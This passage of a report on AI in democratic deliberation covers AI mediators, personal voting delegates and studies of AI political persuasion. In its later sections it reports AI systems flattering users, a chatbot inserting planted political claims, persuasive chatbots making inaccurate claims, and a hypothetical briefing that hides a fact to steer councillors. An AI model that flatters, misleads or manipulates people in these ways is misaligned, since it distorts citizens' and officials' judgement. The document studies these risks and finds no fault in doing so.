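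The guarantee is weak, because one satisfied member is enough to meet it, even if the other 19 all have statements they like less. It also doesn't cover the 12 who want to move, though a report with ten statements would lower the threshold to ten people and so include them. And the proof assumes that the model predicts ratings correctly and finds the best possible statement, which no model does every time. Still, the predictions can be good enough to be useful. In one test, 84 percent of participants said that their assigned statement captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally".

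### From advice to binding decisions

Even an excellent statement may not change what a government does. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) distinguish six "Democracy Levels" by how much power an authority has handed to a democratic process. They designed the levels for decisions about AI, but the levels apply equally well to decisions about a flood scheme.

| Level | What the democratic process does | In the flood case |
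|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The council decides alone. |
| L1 | Informs the decision | Residents make recommendations, and the council uses them as it likes. |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | Residents write a complete plan, which takes effect unless the council amends or vetoes it under rules set in advance. |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The council must carry out the residents' plan if it is feasible and within their remit. |
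| L4 | Starts automatically | Any scheme costing over €50 million triggers a binding process. |
| L5 | Governs itself | Residents also control when and how these processes take place, within a system of checks and balances. |

Camden's consultation was at L1. According to Camden Council's *We Care* (2026), officials invited the cabinet to "note" the residents' expectations. The cabinet did so in July 2026, according to the council, and also agreed to use the findings to influence national policy. The expectations will inform the borough's next care strategy, but the council does not have to meet them.

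An assembly in Taiwan probably had more influence on a law. In March 2024 the government asked citizens how large online platforms should deal with false information, including AI-generated fakes. *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes how the ministry sent 200,000 text messages at random, received 1,760 valid responses, and selected people to match the population by age, gender and residence. The 447 participants met online in 44 groups, using software that managed speaking time, prompted quieter members to speak and produced live transcripts. Fewer than 1% of those invited responded, so the participants may have cared about the subject more than most Taiwanese do.

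Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, says that more than 85 percent of participants were happy with the resulting package of policies, that the rest could live with it, and that "it became law". Taiwan did pass an anti-fraud act that year. It imposes large fines on platforms that fail to remove misleading fakes, such as videos of celebrities promoting products they don't endorse, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*. Tang, citing official sources, says deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 percent.

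It is uncertain how much the assembly contributed to the law. In its own account, the ministry says only that the results would "correspond to" a bill the cabinet had recently proposed, so the government may have wanted the law anyway and gained public backing for it. The result also wasn't binding, since ministers could have ignored it and parliament had the final vote. This makes it another L1 process, though a more influential one than Camden's.

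Ovadya and colleagues warn that if participants are badly informed or unrepresentative, moving to a higher level may only bind an authority to a poor decision. Camden's final panel had 30 members and met for twelve hours over video calls, and few residents would want such a panel to set the care budget.

### Agreement that settles nothing

The easiest way to write a statement everyone accepts is to leave out whatever they disagree about. "The province should protect all its residents fairly" might win unanimous support without helping anyone choose between walls and basins. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper criticism from the scholar Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory. In Volpe's reading, Habermas doesn't think people should organise deliberation around reaching consensus.

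The makers reply that common ground doesn't have to mean agreement on a policy. A group statement can record that people agree on one point and disagree on another, which gives them an agenda for their next meeting. It would help the province's council a great deal to know, for example, that everybody thinks the villages flood too often but that people disagree about whether preventing a rare disaster in the capital is more urgent.

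However, the Habermas Machine selects statements it predicts people will endorse, and people may prefer a statement that avoids a conflict to one that describes it accurately. Its makers warn that in much larger groups the system might produce short, bland statements. Organisers could check for this by asking which options a statement rules out. If it is compatible with both flood schemes, it hasn't helped anyone choose between them. They could also publish several statements selected by a method like Fish's, which would leave the conflict visible.

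### Reasons that get lost

A mediator might also favour the majority. To test this, Tessler and colleagues used software to place each opinion and group statement on a scale from one side of the question to the other. The minority made up 29 percent of a group on average. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques seem to have helped the minority. People's own views still moved more often towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of the discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent.

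But a statement can give a minority's position full weight and still omit the reasons for it. It could include the line "some residents have doubts about the basins" but leave out a villager's warning about the blocked culvert, as a summary of letters might. In a group of five, the villager can raise the warning again in her critique.

Checking an AI's summary becomes harder as groups grow. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* describes a consultation in Warren County, Kentucky, in which AI turned 3,940 ideas from nearly 8,000 residents into a report. Participants could not easily check so much material. For a group of 1,000, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests starting with 100 tables of ten people. The system would write a statement for each table, combine these statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten resulting statements into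 one. People could inspect the statements at every stage.

But the villager's warning would have to make it through all three stages. If each stage kept such a point 70 percent of the time, it would reach the final statement only 34 percent of the time. Organisers could reduce this risk by publishing a list of the points dropped at each stage, with links to the original opinions, and asking somebody who knows the river to read it.

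### A mediator with a slant

Human mediators have biases too, but a small slant in one AI mediator used across a country could push thousands of discussions in the same direction. The Habermas Machine's designers had to decide what to optimise, what data to train on and how to combine rankings. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* notes, the researcher Palomo Hernández argues that all of these choices reflect a view of what deliberation is for.

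The step that predicts rankings is a likely source of bias. Language models may be less accurate about people who write in non-standard English. The Habermas Machine was trained on data from 2,110 people in the UK, too few of whom were over 65. If it predicts older villagers' rankings poorly, it may leave a statement they would have preferred off the shortlist. Participants rank the finalists themselves, so a wrong prediction can't pick the winner directly, but influence over the shortlist is a form of agenda power.

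DeepMind's researchers looked for signs of slant in the online assembly and found no significant link between which side the group statements leaned towards and which side participants moved towards. However, the estimate was slightly positive and came from fairly few discussions, so it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

AI mediators are easier to test for bias than human ones. An outside group could run the same opinions through several models and compare the resulting statements, whereas a human mediator can't repeat the same meeting with different biases. The system's developers also suggest showing participants what it predicted about them so they can correct any errors.

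### Keeping language models out of formal decisions

Lazar and Manuali object not only to the flaws of particular systems but also to automating the parts of democracy that are valuable in themselves, or replacing the fair and transparent procedures that people need to reconcile competing interests. They argue that we shouldn't do either while power and resources are unequal and people disagree deeply about morality and politics. They would keep language models "well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes". They are more hopeful about the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

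The argument about transparency is strongest where predictions replace votes. Anyone can recount ballots, but the only sure way to check a predicted ranking is to ask the person, which makes the prediction unnecessary. A province could answer this part of the objection by using AI only to draft statements, then having residents vote on the drafts and counting the votes as usual.

The argument that some parts of democracy are valuable in themselves is harder to answer. If working out a compromise with one's neighbours is one of them, software that writes the compromise in seconds takes some of that value away. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never talked to each other. For many residents, though, the realistic alternative is no discussion at all. Someone who works nights and would never attend a public meeting may lose nothing by using an AI mediator, and may learn what their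 neighbours think. But mediation still takes time, which the AI delegates in *Habermolt* are meant to save.

Lazar and Manuali's case for keeping language models out also depends on the level of power. It is much stronger at L3, where the mediator's wording could become the decision itself, than at L1, where an elected council can correct the mediator's mistakes before they affect anyone.

### Publics that last

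The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think that much of the research on AI and democracy is based on a mistaken picture of democracy, in which individuals set their interests aside, reason together for a few hours and go home. In their view, people mostly form political opinions in groups, and democracy depends on lasting organisations such as parties, movements and civic associations. Members of these groups compete for power and bargain repeatedly. They accept a defeat because they expect another chance to win, which a single discussion can't provide, however well run it is.

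Their example is ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes 46 Muslim centres and community organisations, 500 childcare centres, churches, rural groups and students. It helped win a large package of social legislation in 2023, when its allies had a one-seat majority in the state senate. Its members have different interests and stay together by continually negotiating those differences.

Both sides of this debate discuss how the United States rewrote its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, donor families, doctors and scientists argued over the formula for at least a decade. The Habermas Machine's makers see the delay as the process's only serious limitation and hope AI could shorten it. Farrell and Han think the long argument turned people with conflicting interests into a public that could accept a compromise. The makers have a point, because patients died while the old rules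 remained in force. But a faster process might have produced a formula that the losing side contested for another decade.

Farrell and Han accept that occasional deliberation can supplement political competition, and consider the Habermas Machine a real innovation. Organisations also leave many people out. In the first phase of Camden's consultation, 59 percent of participants had never taken part in a council decision before. A coalition like ISAIAH could use an AI mediator in its own negotiations, combining the two approaches.

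Still, Camden's experience supports much of their argument. The council attributes the high turnout to its outreach and its ties with local voluntary groups, and says that technology alone doesn't guarantee scale or meaningful engagement. Organisations also matter after a consultation. The cabinet can note a panel's expectations and do little about them, because the panel has finished its work. That would be harder with a carers' association that will still be there at the next election.

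## Personal AI delegates that vote or negotiate

A carer with no free evenings doesn't have time to join a panel like Camden's or a discussion run by an AI mediator. She could instead explain her views once to a personal AI delegate and let it speak or vote for her from then on.

### From digital twins to political proxies

In *Augmented Democracy*, Hidalgo traces his version of this idea to a conversation in Chile in January 2018. A digital twin would predict how its owner would vote on each bill before parliament. It would learn from what the owner tells it, including corrections, and from data such as reading habits and purchases. Owners would keep their data in a store they control and choose a prediction algorithm from an open marketplace. Hidalgo wanted unofficial, non-binding trials, partly because he thought the software agents of the time were far from good enough.

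He also pointed out that if every twin copied the votes of its district's elected representative, the result would be identical to present-day democracy. A country could move away from that system gradually, letting the twins make anywhere from one decision in a million to most of them.

Schneier and Sanders go further in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. Their proxy would vote without consulting its owner when the owner's position is clear from past votes and conversations, and would otherwise ask questions. More speculatively, they imagine a legislature in which millions of proxies debate and vote. Lavi's *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes a similar system in which each owner decides how much freedom to give the delegate.

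*Building Political Superintelligence*, by the political economist Andrew Hall, also describes more modest jobs for a delegate, which could follow school board meetings, claim benefits its owner hasn't claimed, and comment on proposed regulations. Hall would start with trials in which mistakes would do little harm, such as shareholder votes.

These proposals give delegates four different powers:

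| Power | What the delegate does | In the flood case |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Explains the options or recommends one | It tells a villager that the culvert draining the basins often blocks. |
| Predicting | Estimates its owner's view | It predicts that she would choose the basins, and the province publishes the total like a poll. |
| Voting | Casts a vote that counts | It votes for the basins while she is at work. |
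| Bargaining | Trades one thing for another | It accepts a later start on the basins in return for compensation for farmers. |

A delegate's wrong prediction does little harm in an unofficial trial, but it can change the law if it is cast as a vote. To bargain well, a delegate also needs accurate information about how much its owner cares about each issue and what she would give up. IE University says that under Hidalgo's proposal, bots would negotiate with each other to write legislation. Hidalgo himself describes a more cautious plan, in which people's digital twins would begin by voting on bills written by politicians. He says the aim is never to hand the democratic process to "a senate of digital twins".

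### Asking people or watching them

In Susskind's data democracy, a central system instead uses people's behaviour to infer what they want. In the Berggruen Institute's *Digital Technology and Government*, he also considers a version closer to personal delegates, in which AI systems vote for citizens hundreds or thousands of times a day. These systems would use both data about people's lives and the values people had told them. Susskind thinks this could claim to be more democratic than ticking a box every few years, though he adds that more democracy is not always better.

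It matters a great deal whether people have told the system their values, because it can misjudge them from behaviour alone. If location data show that a villager has lived beside the river for thirty years, a system might infer that she doesn't mind the floods, when nobody will buy her house. Someone who drives to work every day may badly want a bus. Behaviour shows what people choose from the options they have, and much of politics is about changing those options.

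Hidalgo's twins could make the same mistake, since they also learn from purchases and reading habits. But their owners could see and correct the prediction, while the villager in a data democracy has no delegate of her own to correct.

### How a delegate works

The delegates on the public platform that *Habermolt* describes go through five steps:

1. The delegate interviews its user about their views.
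2. It writes what it learns into a memory, a plain text that the user can read and edit.
3. At intervals the user sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those on which it thinks it knows enough to represent the user. It writes an opinion, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks all the proposals. A voting rule then picks the winner.
4. Once a week, the platform emails the user about one thing the delegate has done. A language model picks the action most likely to misrepresent the user.
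5. The user can edit or withdraw the opinion, and the platform recalculates the group's result.

Users can also send a delegate to a particular discussion, and the delegate first interviews them about that topic. By May 2026, 159 delegates had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

The opinions that delegates wrote from memory were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. Average similarity within each discussion was 0.745 for opinions written from memory and 0.649 for those written after an interview, on a scale where 1 means that software detects no difference in meaning. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. A likely explanation is that a delegate without information about its user's opinion gives the language model's default answer.

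Longer memories didn't make the opinions more distinctive. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who make time for an interview may already have more unusual views. The study also didn't have users rate how accurate their delegates were, so it shows that the opinions were similar but not how many were wrong.

Of 91 people whose delegates had submitted an opinion on the platform, only eight had ever revised one. This could mean that the delegates were accurate or that hardly anyone read the emails. Correcting a delegate's memory changes what it writes in future but not what it has already written in other discussions, so the more a delegate has done, the more old mistakes its user would have to find and fix by hand.

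A delegate's views may also change as it works. Hall reports that when his team gave AI agents repetitive, grinding tasks, the agents were more likely to start voicing Marxist grievances. Reading thousands of pages of planning documents for its owner might also shift a delegate's views.

### How well models predict voters

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis, includes a direct test of how accurately language models predict people's policy choices. Gudiño-Rosero first published the test with Hidalgo and another colleague in 2024. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals, such as curbing tax evasion or privatising state companies. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then had the models predict the choices of the other half.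 The best model was right 77 percent of the time and several others about 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The models also did better, in 21 of 24 comparisons, than a simple rule that people always choose the proposals of the candidate who shares their ideology. When both proposals came from the same candidate, so the rule could not be used to predict a choice, the models were still right 65 to 77 percent of the time.

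These weren't really personal delegates, because the models had only details such as age, sex, education, location and political leaning for each volunteer in the second half. Two people with the same details would have received the same predictions. Current models are much more capable, and an interview would provide far more information, so a modern delegate should do better, but it may still have some of the same faults. All six models predicted liberals more accurately than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education more accurately than those without. In some tests, when researchers swapped the order of two proposals, models picked the same one less than 70 percent of the time.

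Predictions for groups were better, because many individual errors cancel out. A random 5 percent of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for only about 30 percent of the variation in how popular the proposals were with everyone. Adding a model's predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75 percent. When the sample was a quarter of the volunteers, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points. But this supports using AI to improve polls, which doesn't require anyone to have a delegate.

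*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) studied how people feel about being represented by AI. Each of 746 Americans helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities in three ways, in random order: by joining a discussion themselves, by sending an AI delegate that had interviewed them, and by giving their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. Participants generally agreed that their delegates had represented them accurately and had not said anything they wouldn't have said. That is encouraging, but each person saw a delegate work on only one topic, and it is easy to accept a plausible argument made in your name if you had no firm view before.

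### When errors change the result

Suppose the province's residents vote on the basins through delegates, and 52 percent of residents support the scheme. If the delegates record the wrong vote for 10 percent of people on each side, the scheme receives 0.52 × 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.1 = 51.6 percent of the vote and still passes. Errors that occur at the same rate on both sides shrink the winner's lead, but in a large electorate they won't reverse the result unless delegates are wrong more than half the time.

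Now suppose the delegates misrecord 15 percent of supporters and 5 percent of opponents. They are still right about 90 percent of the time, but the measure receives 0.52 × 0.85 + 0.48 × 0.05 = 46.6 percent and fails. With these error rates, it would pass only if more than 56 percent of residents supported it.

Unequal errors like these are quite likely. If models predict the views of educated people in the capital more accurately than those of villagers, and villagers are the ones who want the basins, most of the errors will be votes wrongly cast against the basins. A supplier could truthfully advertise 90 percent accuracy while its delegates regularly defeated measures that villagers wanted.

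Residents would have to correct errors much more often than Habermolt users did to prevent this. About one in eleven Habermolt users had ever revised an opinion. If the same share of misrecorded residents fixed the error, the basins would still get only 47.1 percent. Nearly two-thirds would have to fix it for the measure to pass. The province could instead ask a random sample of residents how they would vote, compare their answers with their delegates' votes, and calculate the error rate for each side. If the errors could have changed the result, residents should vote again in person.

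### More voice for busy people

The argument for accepting some errors is that most people now take no part in political decisions between elections. Hidalgo gives the example of Decide Madrid, a website where residents could propose and vote on public spending. The city has millions of residents and the latest round at the time had €30 million to spend, but only a few proposals ever received more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean site that let citizens vote on bills before the senate attracted only a few thousand votes per bill after more than a decade. Hidalgo concludes that people lack the time and attention to take part in many decisions, and that better ways of communicating won't change this.

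If he is right, we should compare delegates with the small group that would otherwise take part. If 3 percent of residents answer a consultation, most of them retired homeowners, even fairly inaccurate delegates for everyone might give the council a better idea of what residents want. This argument is strongest for consultations, which few people answer, and much weaker for a general election, where most people already vote.

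### Finer choices and bargains

A government also learns very little from an ordinary ballot. Schneier on Security's *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* compares the ballot to a bottleneck that squeezes a voter's views into a few options. A popular idea can fail in a referendum because of one badly worded clause, and its supporters may wait years for another chance. Schneier and Sanders suggest that AI could help people handle ballots with hundreds of items. A resident could then support basins upstream but reject the proposed site next to the school.

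But votes on separate items can contradict each other. If 60 percent of residents support the basins and 60 percent support cutting the tax that would pay for them, both measures pass, even though as few as 20 percent may want both. Politicians are supposed to combine such wishes into a workable budget. Delegates that replaced politicians would have to compare whole packages or bargain with one another.

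Bargaining can give people more of what they care about most. Suppose the villagers badly want the basins and mildly oppose a new ring road, while people in one suburb badly want the road and mildly oppose the basins. Each group makes up 30 percent of voters, and everyone else opposes both projects. If the projects are voted on separately, each loses 70 to 30. If the two groups' delegates agree to support both, each passes with 60 percent. The villagers and suburbanites gain, but the other 40 percent must help pay for two projects they didn't want. Legislators make similar deals, but voters can ask them to explain what they traded. Millions of small deals between delegates would be much harder to follow.

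So far, AI delegates aren't obviously good at bargaining. In 1,000 simulated discussions that Anthis and colleagues ran about how to govern groups of AI agents, the delegates agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible point. The researchers then had the delegates divide fixed budgets instead, to give them something to disagree about. Hall found almost the opposite problem when he asked agents with different goals to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing done.

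### Unequal delegates and shared suppliers

Some delegates will also be better than others at getting what their users want. Anthis and colleagues simulated 5,947 budget discussions and measured each delegate's influence by how close the final budget came to what its simulated user wanted. Delegates had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact figures. Exaggerated figures also helped, but less than honest ones. Delegates that spoke later had more influence too. Of the five models compared, Claude Opus 5 gave delegates the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

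These differences matter more for bargaining than for voting. A better delegate is more likely to record its owner's view correctly, but it still casts only one vote. In a negotiation, it can get its owner a better deal at other people's expense. If rich residents can pay for better delegates, or experienced users know how to instruct them, bargaining could give these people an advantage that "one person, one vote" was supposed to prevent.

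Human legislators differ in skill and influence, but Tantum Collins suggests in *Democracy on Mars 3* that a system of AI representatives could guarantee everyone equal bargaining power. The province could give everyone the same delegate, limit the length of messages and vary the speaking order. But some people could still instruct their delegates better than others.

A single public delegate would also make everyone depend on the same model, so its mistakes wouldn't cancel out. Hall found that in Japan, AI models recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could read plenty of the party's website but very little from established newspapers. If most left-wing voters relied on such advice, the party could gain seats because newspapers had set up their websites in ways that limited what AI models could read.

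Hidalgo's open marketplace of algorithms should reduce this risk, though perhaps not by much. Some Habermolt users ran their delegates outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, but these delegates' opinions were as similar to one another as those of the platform's own delegates. Suppliers could also steer delegates deliberately, and Hall wonders whether a delegate would faithfully file a complaint against the company that built its model.

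### Views that nobody has debated

A deeper objection is that people may have no settled view for a delegate to report. The philosopher John Tasioulas argues in *The classical key to the AI revolution* (Engelsberg Ideas) that democracy should combine citizens' considered judgements about the common good, not just their preferences. Even if an AI system could identify those judgements, nothing would ensure that people had formed them through informed debate with their equals. A resident of the capital may prefer the walls until she meets a family whose kitchen floods every few years, but a delegate working from an interview she gave before that meeting would still vote for the walls.

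The budget experiment gives some idea of how much people miss by sending a delegate. Participants moved an average of 15.4 percentage points of their own budgets after taking part in a discussion themselves and 13.9 points after a delegate took part for them, a small but statistically significant difference. The interview may have made people think, they may have changed their minds when they saw the result, or some may simply have given different numbers the second time. Everyone else in the "direct" discussion was an AI agent playing a part, so the experiment doesn't show what people would lose by no longer arguing with their neighbours.

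People preferred to speak for themselves, rating their own discussions 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for delegates and 6.1 for the single AI. Delegates closed about half of the gap between the single AI and people's own discussions, or 68 percent of it on a more detailed satisfaction questionnaire. People rated delegates almost as fair as taking part themselves. One participant felt that their delegate had been "steamrolled", and another felt they had "no agency in the discussion".

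Defenders can reply that many people already vote without debating anything, and that a delegate could make them think more. Collins imagines an adviser that, like a good teacher or friend, notices when someone wants both lower taxes and better schools, explains the conflict, and asks what they would give up. But he admits that it is hard to distinguish helping people sort out their own views from persuading them to adopt new ones.

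Over time, people who trust their delegates may also stop trying to understand what they are voting for, which Gudiño-Rosero calls political deskilling. They would then be less able to notice a delegate's mistakes, so they would make fewer of the corrections that are supposed to keep it faithful, even as they came to depend on it more.

### Privacy and the secret ballot

A delegate needs a lot of data about its owner. Collins mentions using location data to see whether a new bike lane changed someone's commute, or sleep data to see whether building work keeps them awake, which he admits sounds "invasive and terrifying". Gudiño-Rosero warns that a government that turned authoritarian could use the same records to watch and control people. He suggests collecting less, since basic demographic details were enough to improve estimates for groups. But a delegate with only those details would vote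 the same way for everyone who shared them, and so would misrepresent anyone who disagreed with the rest of their group.

Votes need stronger protection than most personal data. Lavi answers the privacy objection by arguing that armies and banks manage to protect their secrets, that people now care less about keeping their politics private, and that they might no longer need anonymity if power were widely shared. In the last two arguments, Lavi overlooks threats from people close to the voter. A secret ballot also protects a worker from her employer and a wife from her husband, and it makes buying votes risky because sellers can't prove how they voted. A delegate keeps a record that someone could force its owner to reveal.

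One remedy is to let people secretly change their delegates' votes until the polls close, so that the record can't prove how they finally voted. Estonia has a similar rule for online voting, in which a later vote replaces an earlier one. For important elections, it would be safer if delegates only informed their owners, who would then vote in a booth as usual.

### Predicting a choice and making one

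Even if delegates overcame all these problems, and the carer's delegate voted for the basins as she would have, it wouldn't be obvious whether the delegate had exercised her autonomy or bypassed it.

Being predictable doesn't make the carer less free. Her sister could also have guessed her vote, and the carer would still have made the choice herself. The problem arises when the prediction replaces her choice. In one version of the story, she asked the delegate to handle flood policy, read its short explanation and had a week to change the vote. In another, a system worked out her view from her phone records and never told her. Both systems cast the vote she would have cast, so accuracy can't be what makes the first vote hers. The second system is like the assistant in Slater's example, who orders the right furniture without asking.

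The first delegate is closer to Bob in Pettit's example, who holds the keys to Andrea's alcohol cupboard on terms she set. The delegate has power over its user's vote, but she set the limits of that power and can take it back. Her control matters only if she can realistically use it. If she gets a hundred notices a week and reads none of them, her right to change the votes does little to make them her own.

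Predictions also become doubtful when she hasn't made up her mind. She might give one answer today and another after an evening with the flooded families, and neither predicts "her view" more accurately than the other. A delegate that votes on its best guess makes up her mind for her, so it should instead tell her that she seems undecided.

Schneier and Sanders would have AI delegates consult their owners when unsure. Delegates should also ask when a decision is important, however sure they are. Even if a delegate were 99 percent certain that a villager would vote against moving her village, she would still want to cast that vote herself. If there were 300 measures a year and the delegate asked about the most important 5 percent, she would have 15 decisions to make, which is manageable for most people.

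Even if every resident freely chose a delegate, the province could lose some of its collective self-government, because the delegates might pass a law that hardly any resident had heard of. The province could guard against this by making a result binding only if, say, a third of residents had personally confirmed their delegates' votes. Otherwise the result would go to the council as advice. Some good measures would fail because too few residents bothered to confirm their delegates' votes, but the council could still adopt them.

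## How AI advice can manipulate collective decisions

A delegate that accurately reports a person's opinion does not protect that opinion from manipulation. If a chatbot persuaded the carer to support the basins, her delegate will vote for them, and whoever shaped the chatbot will have gained a vote. Councillors who read an AI briefing, and residents who ask an assistant about the flood schemes before a referendum, are vulnerable to the same manipulation.

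### Persuasion, framing, error and manipulation

Trying to change people's minds is a normal part of politics, so a definition of manipulation has to identify what makes some attempts wrong. An AI system's message is manipulative if, first, it has its form because that form moves people towards some result or reaction and, second, it influences them other than by helping them judge the question, so that it would be much less effective if they saw how it worked.

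Persuasion meets only the first condition, because a sound argument for the basins is still sound after you learn that the speaker lives in one of the villages. Framing is the choice of how to present the same facts. Planners can say that the walls would keep 95 homes in 100 dry or that they would let 5 in 100 flood, and they have to choose some wording. Framing becomes manipulation only when somebody chooses the wording for its influence on people and hides the other version. An error can mislead people just as badly, but its effect on them is not why it occurs.

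Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, defines manipulation very broadly, as any action that shifts a society's combined values in the direction the actor wants, including teaching ethics and campaigning for women's suffrage. This definition helps find the weak points of a voting system, but it is too broad to explain what a bad adviser does wrong.

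An AI system can manipulate a collective decision without making a false statement. Suppose it briefs councillors on proposed flood basins and leaves out a culvert that blocks every November. If the system's owner wants the basins built and had it omit the culvert, the briefing is manipulative, because councillors would discount it if they found out. The same text would be ordinary advocacy under the heading "The case for the basins", and the omission would be an error if the system had no information about the culvert. Nobody can tell from the text alone which of these it is.

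Flattery also fits the definition, although it favours neither scheme. Suppose a villager's assistant tells her that she has seen something the engineers missed, but it would have praised a supporter of the walls just as warmly. The compliment would mean little to her if she knew that. Across a province, such assistants would make both sides more confident and less willing to compromise.

The hardest case to classify is a system that learns by itself to use phrasings that win approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users excessively. The company later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. It seems better to call such cases manipulation, even though a definition that requires intent would exclude them, and to treat intent as a separate question about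 whom to blame. The phrasing is there because it works on people, just as if an advertising agency had chosen it, and users are no better protected.

### Where the steering comes from

An owner or a government can steer an AI system through its instructions or training. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recount in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed because the claims were so out of place, a mistake a more careful owner would avoid.

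Outsiders can manipulate a system's advice without controlling the system, by changing the text it draws on. Apparently nobody intended the Japanese chatbots to recommend the Communist Party, but a lobby could deliberately fill the web with pages praising the walls. Baum also warns of adversarial inputs, meaning data that someone has altered to make a system misinterpret it, and of people who trick the designers.

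AI advice can be slanted without anyone choosing the slant. This happened in an experiment in which Velez and colleagues told a chatbot to argue either for or against a universal basic income, depending on the user.

 

The chatbot raised the subject in an average of 3.0 conversations per user when arguing for the policy, but 1.8 when arguing against it. Its arguments against the policy often began by acknowledging the benefits, while its arguments in favour often left out the drawbacks. The researchers had not instructed it to treat the two sides differently in either way.

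### What the experiments found

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Averaged across versions of the experiment, the conversations moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side. Among participants who had talked to GPT-4o and were contacted again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

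Tailoring arguments to the person, which many people fear most, added less than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Telling a model to pack the conversation with information helped more, raising its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the user's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 to 9 points, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o.

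The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, but when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people 15.9 points, with about 30 percent of its claims inaccurate. Lying didn't seem to make the models more persuasive, since a model told to invent facts did no better. The falsehoods look more like a by-product of making so many claims, so a campaign could spread them unintentionally.

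In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, two months before the 2024 US election. On a 100-point scale, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that about a third of the US effect remained after a month. They add that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims across countries and models, even though the researchers had told all the chatbots to stick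 to facts.

Newer models do better when compared with human persuasion. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), conversations with AI raised support by 20 percentage points for letting immigrants without legal status pay lower college fees, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

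*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight paid hours each and competed for cash prizes. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human typing speed, which suggests that the advantage came from the amount of text it could produce. People were also bad at spotting falsehoods. The share of their partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether they thought the partner had made things up. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

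Changing opinions is different from getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, this raised signing by 19.7 percentage points on average, and by 23.7 points with the most effective strategy. The approach that changed opinions most was the least effective at winning signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised. Although the experiment didn't test flattery, an assistant that flatters its user by praising their views might therefore affect who turns up to vote, even if it changes few minds.

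These chatbots were all instructed to persuade. Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested something closer to a biased adviser in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). They had 299 American Democrats and Republicans form opinions on little-known policies and divide a city's budget with help from a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Those given a biased chatbot moved towards its slant, even when it opposed their own party's position.

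Not all of this influence is manipulation. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still influenced them. Influence based on false claims is harder to defend, since people would presumably have discounted those claims if they had known they were false.

### From paid experiments to real politics

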